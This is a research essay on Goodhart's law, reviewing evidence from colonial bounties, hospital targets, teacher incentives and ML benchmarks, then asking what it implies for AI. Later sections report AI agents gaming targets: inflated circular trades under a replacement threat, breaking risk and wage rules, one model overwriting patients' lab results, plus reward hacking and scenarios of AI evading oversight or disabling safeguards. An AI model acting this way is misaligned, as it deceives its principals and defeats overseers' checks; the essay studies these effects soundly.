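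John and colleagues built their theory on a collection of this kind. They list about two dozen cases in which someone had invoked Goodhart's law or a related idea, and give the source of each claim of failure. This is a sensible way to study how proxies fail, but it leaves out proxies that kept working, so it can't show how common failure is.

Two examples illustrate the second premise. If a target has worked well for ten years, a believer in the law can answer that the pressure was too weak or that the collapse is still to come. If staff cheated a little while the service improved a lot, the believer can point to the cheating. Strathern's sentence fits all of these outcomes, but some of them would contradict a more exact claim, such as one predicting a reversal or net harm within a stated period.

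Published scepticism about the law often concerns its usefulness. In Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, the business writer Cedric Chin accepts that the phenomenon exists but complains that the law is no guide to dealing with it. He prefers a list, attributed to the management consultant Brian Joiner, of what people can do when under pressure to meet a target: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Popular accounts of the law usually leave out improving the system.

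Chin's main example is Amazon, which once judged its retail teams by how many new product pages they created. The teams added items that few customers wanted, and sales did not rise. Managers noticed because they compared such measures with sales every week, and they revised the measure several times, ending with the share of page views for which the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping. But Amazon is a famous success, and former executives supplied the story, so this example is as much a chosen one as the failures are.

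The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* suggests that "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for failing to test the outcomes one wants. If that is right, many of the examples involve badly designed tests, and a better test might have remained a good measure after it became a target.

### Cobras

In the full version of the cobra story, the British in Delhi cancelled the bounty when they discovered the breeding, the breeders released their snakes, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, Le Breton (2024) attributes the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence for the story. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) also calls the story apocryphal.

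The most detailed check of the cobra-breeding story is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group. The society searched newspapers and government records from the period, and the bounties it found were in Madras, Bombay, Bengal and other provinces. Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 in March of that year to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 the government halved the payment and limited it to cobras. A newspaper then mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but added that there was so much wild land that the supply of snakes seemed unlimited.

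The allegation influenced policy before anyone investigated it. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding", but it cited no case of breeding. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the allegation. The society's secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and so worth a reward. He wanted the government to encourage this, which was reasonable because those snakes would otherwise have hatched in the wild.

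The Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Records from other provinces cannot rule out breeding in Delhi, but the best-known example of the law still seems to rest on a rumour that contemporary experts rejected.

### Rats and pigs

The evidence from Hanoi is much better. The historian Michael Vann, who published the story in 2003, described his sources in an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In a French archive he found about a hundred forms recording how many rats were killed each day from April to July 1902. The numbers rose from a few hundred to more than 20,000, then fell to zero, and nothing in the file explained why. He pieced together the rest from memoirs, medical records and other archives, as he recalls in *Interview with Michael G.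 Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). Officials had discovered rats without tails outside the city, then rat farms in suburban villages, and then a trade that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

People in Hanoi did game the bounty, but the evidence that it left the city with more rats is weaker. John and colleagues say that residents released the farmed rats and the population surged. In both interviews Vann describes the farms and the smuggling, and he tells Franceschini that people cut off rats' tails and released the animals to breed. But he mentions neither a release of farmed rats when the bounty ended nor a surge afterwards. Retellers may have taken that ending from the cobra story, which ends with a release. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* adds an outbreak of plague in 1906, with at least 263 deaths, and blames the infected rats. But ships and trains were already bringing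 rats from plague areas in China, and the new sewers suited them, so an outbreak was likely with or without the bounty.

The forms record how many rats were killed, but nobody seems to have counted how many were left. The decline in July could mean that there were fewer rats, fewer hunters or less money to pay them. The podcast Freakonomics places the peak, 20,114 rats on 12 June, before the public bounty, when the city was relying on hired exterminators. If that order is right, rat farms don't explain the most striking number in the story.

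Fernández-Dols applies his objection about untranslatable goals to Hanoi, and denies that the count of dead rats was a faulty proxy. He argues that the French wanted an ideal France in a tropical city where their own sewers bred rats, which was impossible, and that residents who delivered tails were keeping everyone happy under rules nobody could satisfy. He may be right that no measure could have saved the campaign, but tails from farmed rats still misled officials about how many sewer rats were dead.

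Freakonomics also reports a bounty for which someone did measure the goal. In 2007 Fort Benning, an American army base, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Rob Holtfreter, a researcher who tracked the pigs, had estimated there were about 1,000. A year and a half later hunters had turned in more than 1,000 tails, and the population had grown. Local meat processors had heard of people trying to buy tails from farm pigs. But a drought was also ending, and the base had given hunters kitchen waste to use as bait, which fed the pigs well. The bait would have increased the number of pigs even if every tail had been genuine.

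### The four-hour target in English hospitals

Better data exist for a target in English emergency departments than for any of the bounties. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, compared with the average of $140 it received for treating a patient.

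Critics had good reasons to expect gaming. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compare the English system of health targets with Soviet planning, where managers routinely sacrificed quality to meet quotas. They cite a target that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours, which led many practices to refuse bookings more than 48 hours ahead. They also warn of threshold effects, in which a service exceeding its target lets its performance fall to the target level.

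In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman looked for the harmful side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target, using data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. Waiting times fell sharply, and they found no evidence of any of these effects.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did find distortion in data on individual patients. Over 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the deadline, according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research. Doctors also admitted more patients to the hospital, which raised the government's payments for inpatients by about 5%. These extra patients received little further treatment, which suggests that many were admitted only to meet the deadline.

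Yet Gruber and colleagues estimate that the NHS's four-hour target for emergency departments shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* puts the cost at about $43,000 for each additional year of life.

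Gruber and colleagues had to estimate these effects indirectly, because the target applied everywhere in England at once and there are no systematic data on waits from before it. They used the distribution of waits away from the four-hour mark to estimate how long patients would have waited without a deadline. They then compared outcomes, assuming that the patients whom doctors hurried were otherwise like those with similar waits. The patients' recorded characteristics support this assumption, but unrecorded differences could still bias the result.

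They also checked whether the fall in deaths came from the shorter waits or the extra admissions. The target's effect on waits varied with the severity of the case, while its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a later study of over 5 million English patients that fits this explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission, though it was observational.

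The four-hour target therefore did no net harm despite the gaming, and probably had a large net benefit. This may be partly because emergency patients benefit from shorter waits, so even a doctor who cares only about meeting the target will often help them. Other waiting-time targets may have been more harmful. The Office of Health Economics describes a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with more readmissions, possibly because some hospitals freed beds by sending patients home too early.

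### Teacher bonuses in India and Kenya

Two randomized trials of teacher pay produced opposite results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, and *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied primary schools in Kenya.

| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 200 with bonuses, 100 without | 50 with prizes, 50 without |
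| Basis of the reward | average improvement of a teacher's or school's pupils | a school's average marks, compared with other schools |
| Size of the reward | on average 3% of a year's pay | 21–43% of a month's pay for winners |
| Rewarded tests | up 0.27 in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years | up |
| Other tests | up 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies | no gain |
| Change in teaching | more homework, practice tests and extra classes | more exam preparation, but no more homework and no better attendance |

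The Kenyan trial shows score inflation more convincingly than the comparisons from Kentucky and Texas, because the schools that could win prizes were chosen at random. It does not show net harm, since pupils did no worse on the other tests. In India, pupils improved even in subjects that earned their teachers nothing, and they improved on both routine questions and questions that required understanding.

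The size of the reward doesn't explain the difference, because 3% of a year's pay is 36% of a month's, well within the Kenyan range. The Indian tests were set outside the schools and included questions designed to make rote learning insufficient. If that explains the difference, it supports the blogger's point about testing for the right outcomes. But the trials also differed in country, payment rule and many other ways, so we can't tell from two results which difference mattered. Someone who knew only Goodhart's law would have predicted the same failure in both trials.

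Individual trials can also be chosen to suit an argument. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) reduced this problem by pooling 2,188 estimates from 49 studies. On average, managing public bodies by performance measures improved their performance slightly, and the effect was two to three times as large where organizations followed recommended practice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that targets usually do net harm. But an improvement in a rewarded measure may be partly score inflation, so the average is most informative where the studies measured something that was not rewarded.

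### Test sets that researchers use again and again

The dispute also arises in machine learning. Researchers compare image-recognition programs on a fixed set of test photographs and keep the methods that score well. After years of this, one would expect the surviving methods to do better on those photographs than on others.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether repeated use had spoiled the test set for ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled photographs. They built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs finished in nearly the same order as before. If repeated use had spoiled the old test, the newest programs should have lost the most. Instead, each point of progress on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a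 point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. The old scores overstated accuracy on new photographs, but they still showed which programs were better.

Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Entrants see their scores on one set of data throughout a competition, but their scores on a second set, used only once, decide the winner. The two sets of scores generally agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting. This is better evidence than a list of anecdotes because the sample included competitions whether or not anything had gone wrong.

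More recent rankings of chatbots have fared worse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two unnamed models. Some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high, even if no version had learned to please the voters. Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received far more of the Arena's data than others, and that training on such data greatly improved performance on the Arena's kind of question. These findings are compatible with the results from Kaggle, because entrants there cannot see their scores in the final ranking before deciding which to publish.

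Benchmarks can also miss differences that matter at work. ImageNet and Kaggle scores carried over to fresh data of the same kind, but a program can do equally well on old and new photographs and still be useless to a radiologist. Similarly, two chatbots could have the same average benchmark score even though one does much better when experts grade its work on tasks from their own jobs. Such a gap need not be a Goodhart effect, because the benchmarks may never have been a good guide to that work. Showing that optimization had made them worse would require the same comparison for earlier models.

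### Replies to the sceptic

In the first premise, the sceptic overlooks a bias in the other direction. Governments announce their successes, while gaming that works well goes unnoticed and so never becomes an example. Bevan and Hood point out that when the reported figures show a target has been met, a ministry may be unable to tell which of four things is true: all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has manipulated the data. So we can't estimate the rate of failure from the familiar examples, and we don't know whether they exaggerate it.

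A tendency can also be real even when something else usually outweighs it. The four-hour target pushed doctors towards both needless admissions and faster treatment, and the faster treatment mattered more. Someone who claims only that targets create pressure to distort can accept that deaths fell. Where researchers find no distortion, as Kelman and Friedman did, their tests may have been too weak to detect it, as happened with tests of the Lucas critique. But the pressure can also be weak. In the experiments on lying, participants gave up most of the money they could have gained by lying.

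This reply defends only the claim that targeting a measure tends to make it worse, which is weaker than Strathern's popular claim that the measure stops being good. A minister deciding whether to set a target needs to know how strong this effect is compared with the target's benefits. Researchers can sometimes measure the effect separately, as Gruber and colleagues did with admissions and as others did in Kenya with second tests.

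The second premise also fails for the more exact versions of the law, some of which are theorems. Under their assumptions, the formula for how far top scorers fall short and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on incomplete proxies hold regardless of anecdotes. But they don't show how often real targets meet those assumptions. Predictions can help show that. Unlike the slogan, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-n curve could have been proved wrong, but it correctly predicted results far beyond the range they had fitted it to.

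The sceptic's criticism therefore holds for the usual collection of examples and the popular wording, but it does not extend to particular Goodhart effects that researchers have measured against an independent standard.

### What a fair test would sample

To find out how often targets fail, researchers would have to choose the targets before looking at the results. England's health service would have been a good place to start, because from 2001 the government gave each organization in it a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Researchers could list the targets in systems like this one, draw 100 at random, and decide in advance how large a change would count as a failure and how many years to wait for it.

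Researchers would then need a measure of each goal that nobody was rewarded for meeting, and a comparison with places that had no such target or applied less pressure. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives an example of such a comparison. Every country in the United Kingdom had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England made this part of a public ranking. A full test would also compare patient outcomes, because response times are the proxy.

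A sample of 100 targets would be enough for a rough answer. If 5% of all targets do net harm, the sample will usually contain between 1 and 9 harmful ones, and if 20% do, between 12 and 28. If nobody measured a target's goal, researchers should report that target as unknown and not replace it with an easier case, since a goal that is hard to measure may also be easy to neglect.

For AI, researchers could sample from all the benchmarks that developers cited when they released models in a given year. They would write new questions for each sampled benchmark and collect tasks from people who use the models at work. They would test older models too, to see whether the benchmark had become a worse guide over time. A similar study of training would need a random sample of a developer's runs. Published papers on reward hacking are a poor substitute, because researchers have little reason to write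 up a run in which the reward worked as intended.

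## What institutional evidence can say about AI

Researchers have measured some Goodhart effects in institutions against an independent standard, as they did with the Kenyan teachers' prizes. Whether such findings help AI developers depends on the second step of the transfer argument, that if two cases share a mechanism, findings about one support conclusions about the other. This step is too broad as stated, because a shared mechanism supports only some conclusions. A stove fire and a forest fire share a mechanism, so someone who knows only stoves can correctly infer that dry trees will burn better than wet ones. But they can't work out how far a forest fire will spread, because a stove's iron walls contain its fire.

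### Two tests for an argument by analogy

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for arguing by analogy. The arguer must state the relation that produced the result in the known case, and must have reason to think that this relation could hold in the new case. There is no such reason if the new case lacks something essential to the relation. In Kenya, teachers gained from higher marks and exam preparation was an easy way to raise them, so marks rose without a gain on other tests. The same relation could hold for a language model that has an easy way to get a high reward, since the relation does not require a salary or a classroom. Meeting both requirements makes a conclusion plausible enough to take seriously, but does not show how probable it is.

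Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), asks for a closer comparison. To find out whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people, toxicologists compare the steps where the species are likely to differ, such as how the liver breaks the chemical down, because they cannot compare every process in the two bodies. Steel also warns that the reasoning can become circular, since researchers who had to know everything about the human body before relying on rats would no longer need to study rats.

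### Where people and AI systems are likely to differ

Gaming has several steps. Someone finds a cheap way to raise the proxy, uses it, escapes correction, and perhaps repeats it elsewhere.

| Difference | Step it affects | Direction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems try more answers, faster | finding an exploit | more gaming, and sooner |
| Law, reputation and conscience restrain people | using it | more gaming, unless training has instilled something similar |
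| Trainers can alter the agent itself | correction | less gaming, if they notice the flaw |
| Trainers can rerun the agent and restore earlier versions | correction | less gaming, and less lasting harm |
| Trainers can inspect its reasoning and internal activity | correction | less gaming, unless training teaches it to hide |
| Many copies of one model work at once | repetition | more harm from each flaw, but more chances to notice it |

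Speed alone can matter a great deal. If one attempt in 10,000 finds an exploit, a person who tries something new every day will take about 27 years on average to find it. A model that produces a million answers in training will find it about a hundred times, and each success makes the next more likely.

A developer can remove a model's equivalent of a salesperson's wish for commission, which an employer cannot do with the salesperson. But this and the trainers' other advantages help only if someone notices that something is wrong, while the faster search and the missing restraints have their effects regardless.

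### That some reward hacking will occur

The most modest inference from institutions to AI is that some AI systems will hack their rewards. It passes both tests because it requires only an incomplete proxy, pressure to optimize that proxy, and an exploit that is easier than the task. None of the differences in the table reliably removes all three conditions.

However, developers no longer need evidence from schools to learn this. METR's results for o3 are better evidence about AI than any number of altered answer sheets. This is an example of Steel's circle, because researchers who have studied AI training closely enough to confirm that it resembles a school have already seen the reward hacking.

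Evidence from institutions could still help us understand AI systems that do not exist yet, although today's models are usually a closer comparison. Evidence about staff is the better guide only where future systems will resemble staff more than today's models do, perhaps in knowing who audits them or in dealing with the same partners for years.

### Which forms it will take

People who know institutions can also predict particular kinds of gaming. Auditors know, for example, that companies under pressure to meet sales targets sometimes sell goods back and forth so that each can record revenue. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), a project of Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, looked for such circular trades in a simulated coffee market, where six AI agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Both roasters were told they would be replaced if they didn't reach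 $20,000 in revenue within 30 days.

GPT-6 Astra ran one coffee roaster. When another copy of it ran the rival, the two made a circular trade at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price. Kimi K3.1 Pro also joined such trades in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. In longer runs without a target, none of the evaluated models sent its rival a message.

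In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models make decisions over 30 periods, with memory of earlier ones. The target rose every ten periods for one group and stayed fixed for a control group.

| Share of decisions that broke the rule | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, with a limit on risky holdings | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
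| Setting wages, with a legal minimum | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Control groups | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The control groups are valuable because long tasks can cause failures on their own. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents satisfy fewer constraints. But Ling and colleagues' investing agents broke the limit only when no permitted trade could meet the target, and the final wage target was below the legal minimum. The experiment therefore compares targets that agents could meet within the rules with targets they could not, and provides little evidence about how violations grow while compliance is still possible.

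In a separate test, a user explicitly asked the models to exceed the limit on risky holdings, and all eight refused. When given only a target return, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their trades. A developer who tested only whether the models obeyed bad requests would have missed these violations.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks with performance targets. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. One version of each task ordered the agent to ensure the result, and the other only described what a good result would bring. Where both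 versions ran, the direct order raised the overall violation rate only from 29% to 34%.

A fourth experiment is weaker evidence of gaming. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had several service agents compensate the same customer under a shared cap. Together the agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and under stronger performance pressure they paid more and checked earlier payments less often. Ma and colleagues call this "KPI gaming", after the key performance indicators companies use to judge staff. But each payment could be within its agent's own limit, so the overspending may have come from poor coordination.

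### Responding to a target or imitating people

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of managers who falsified figures to keep their jobs. A prompt about a board, a target and a threat of replacement may simply lead a model to continue that story. If so, the similarity between how AI agents and institutions behave is not independent evidence, because the models learned the behavior from accounts of institutions.

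One of Li and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. Two tasks required an agent to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and report the result. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The roles may have evoked different stories. The models may also have judged the consequences differently, as a person might, since a false grant application can be a crime.

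Other evidence is harder to explain as imitation. Sugiura and colleagues replaced the revenue target with one for net income. Under simple accounting rules, two copies of GPT-6 Astra made inflated circular trades in all three runs. When the simulation revalued leftover stock at market prices, which removed most of the profit from such trades, they made them in only one run. Instead, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers near the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation accepted. They had changed the scheme to suit the rules of this simulation. Even so, human accounts of fraud may have given them the general idea.

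Models also differ from people in ways we would not expect if they simply copied human behavior. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compared the two in strategic games, and every study reported at least one measurable difference. In one, a model shared money more fairly than people do, and in another, models guessed numbers in a more sophisticated way. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers instructed to care about overall efficiency often traded at a loss when they could have stayed out at no cost.

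*Artificial Effort* (2026) has a design that could help separate the explanations. It independently varies whether the model is offered pay for each correct answer and whether it is asked to behave like a human. Researchers could replace the offer of pay with a revenue target. If the target led to fraud only when the model was asked to behave like a human, imitation would be the likely cause.

The experiments therefore partly test the transfer argument, for AI agents that do the work of staff under a stated target. They show more than imitation, at least for GPT-6 Astra, but they do not test whether training goes wrong in the same way as institutions, because the pressure came from a prompt and the models did not change. In training, the reward changes the model. None of the four experiments gave the same task to people.

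### How large or dangerous it will be

Inferences from institutions to AI about the size of the harm fail Steel's test, because the size depends on the steps where people and AI systems differ. In Chicago, two policies together roughly doubled a low rate of cheating in weaker classrooms. Ling and colleagues' investing agents went from no violations to violations in most decisions after one change of target, while Li and colleagues found one model with no violations. Neither result could have been predicted from the Chicago figure. The curves for organizations and AI training don't help either, because their axes measure different things.

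Economists and AI researchers have argued about the most serious version of this question, whether people who delegate to very capable AI will end up worse off. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual loss of control in which machine learning makes it easier to pursue whatever people can measure quickly. Police might reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. AI systems that seek influence could also learn to game any standard people apply to them, until people can no longer recover control.

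The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this does not fit principal–agent theory, which studies people who delegate work they cannot fully observe. Agents can exploit what the principal does not see to earn "agency rents", gains beyond what it takes to hire them. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He notes that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents stay modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off choosing more capable advisers, and he places the burden of argument on those who expect AI to be radically different.

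Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano about this for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and he replied that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents could accumulate until AI systems had more influence than people, and the worst harm would come later, from how they used it. For example, if total wealth grows by 3% a year and AI systems take 1% of people's wealth each year, then after a century people are seven times as rich as before but own only 37% of the total.

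Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the theory can rule out sudden disasters. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes a catastrophic surprise from the start. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson replied in the comments that his claim was only about the burden of argument, and that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory. That is a fair defence of economic theory in general, but here the assumption excludes the event in dispute, so by Bartha's standard the finding of modest rents does not carry over to AI. For the same reason, the theory does not support predictions of disaster either.

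In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong argues that Hanson relies on institutions or rivals to stop AI agents from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson think institutions could enforce contracts while AI systems are about as capable as people, but not if the systems overpower those institutions. They suggest looking at military security as well as economics, since guards have sometimes killed the kings they protected. Hanson's young monarch would have reason to fear a capable guard even if capable ministers were helpful.

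*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to current language-model agents on the grounds that they hide information and have goals of their own. Examples of hidden information are easy to find in such systems, but it is much less certain that the agents have their own goals.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses economics to compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. A contract for peas may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten, because nobody can foresee everything. Courts and customs fill such gaps for people, but a training process has no court to interpret the reward, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can supply the missing terms itself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did something like this in the coffee market. Its instructions left the method entirely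 to its judgment, yet it refused the circular trade because the revenue would have no economic substance.

The most extreme claim is that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, would lead to human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* takes no position on whether it is true, and asks what a model would need in order to test the argument for it. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot show whether a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. Likewise, a model of this argument must meet several conditions:

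- What people value must be hard to define within it.
- The agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment.
- Outcomes that represent extinction must be possible.
- The agent must have some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself, working through others or disabling the safeguards.

A model that met all of these conditions might be too complex for anyone to solve, and an experiment might require building the dangerous system. School systems satisfy some of the conditions. Good education is hard to define, and the teachers who cheated in Atlanta had access to the answer sheets used to check their work. But no school has close to unlimited power to pursue marks, and its worst outcomes are nowhere near extinction. Decades of school tests, which have done damage but caused no catastrophe, are therefore no evidence about whether extreme optimization is safe or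 deadly.

### Which remedies carry over

Using several measures can help in both domains, but only against errors that the measures do not share. Suppose each reward model's error has one part shared by all the models, with variance s, and a separate part of its own, with variance u. The average of k models then has an error variance of s + u/k. If s and u are both 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, but adding more models can never bring it below 0.5.

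Experiments with reward models fit this pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that combining several models' scores cautiously, such as by using the lowest score, almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) also found that ensembles helped, but some hacks survived because all the models made similar mistakes. Similarly, the second tests in Kentucky and Kenya would lose much of their value if a ministry began to reward them too, because teachers could prepare pupils for both.

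The evidence for audits is strong where the agent can anticipate them. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to certainty reduced missing spending on Indonesian village road projects by 8 percentage points. Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt for two copies of GPT-6 Astra, either a warning that an auditor would review every trade or a statement that such trades were fraud.

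| Prompt | Runs with an inflated circular trade | Average revenue | Average net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target only | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| With audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

Either sentence ended the fraud. But the bad target was still in place, and the agents then chased revenue by selling real coffee below cost, and lost money. Owners who wanted profit would be worse off than before, though those who wanted honest accounts would be pleased. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the loss precisely, but the change of method is what one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom's model of several tasks.

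A warning cannot deter a program that has no concept of an audit, such as the one that played the boat game, but an audit or held-out test still helps by showing the developer what to fix. Ma and colleagues used records of the overspending to repair the workflow, then tested the repair more quickly than most employers could. The agents stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, though the test covered only one model setup.

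This advantage shrinks if developers train the model on what the audit finds, because the audit then becomes part of the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that improving an evaluation may be self-defeating if a capable agent can damage it faster than people can improve it. Nobody has proved this, but institutions offer the simple precaution of keeping the agent away from the people who judge it and the records they use.

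Developers have better evidence about weak incentives and limits on training than institutions do, because AI researchers have often compared penalties and stopping points. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need to limit optimization because they cannot tell in advance at what point it will become harmful. This also makes the limit hard to set. Regular tests during training can help, but only with harms that they detect in time.

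Some institutional remedies stop working when AI changes one step of the process they protect. Scientists guard against p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a significant result appears, by registering their analysis before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this does not protect studies in which a language model generates or labels the data. A researcher could try hundreds of prompts on the model and then register the one that gave the desired result. The proposed remedy is to register the analysis for the next model, which the researcher has had no chance to try.
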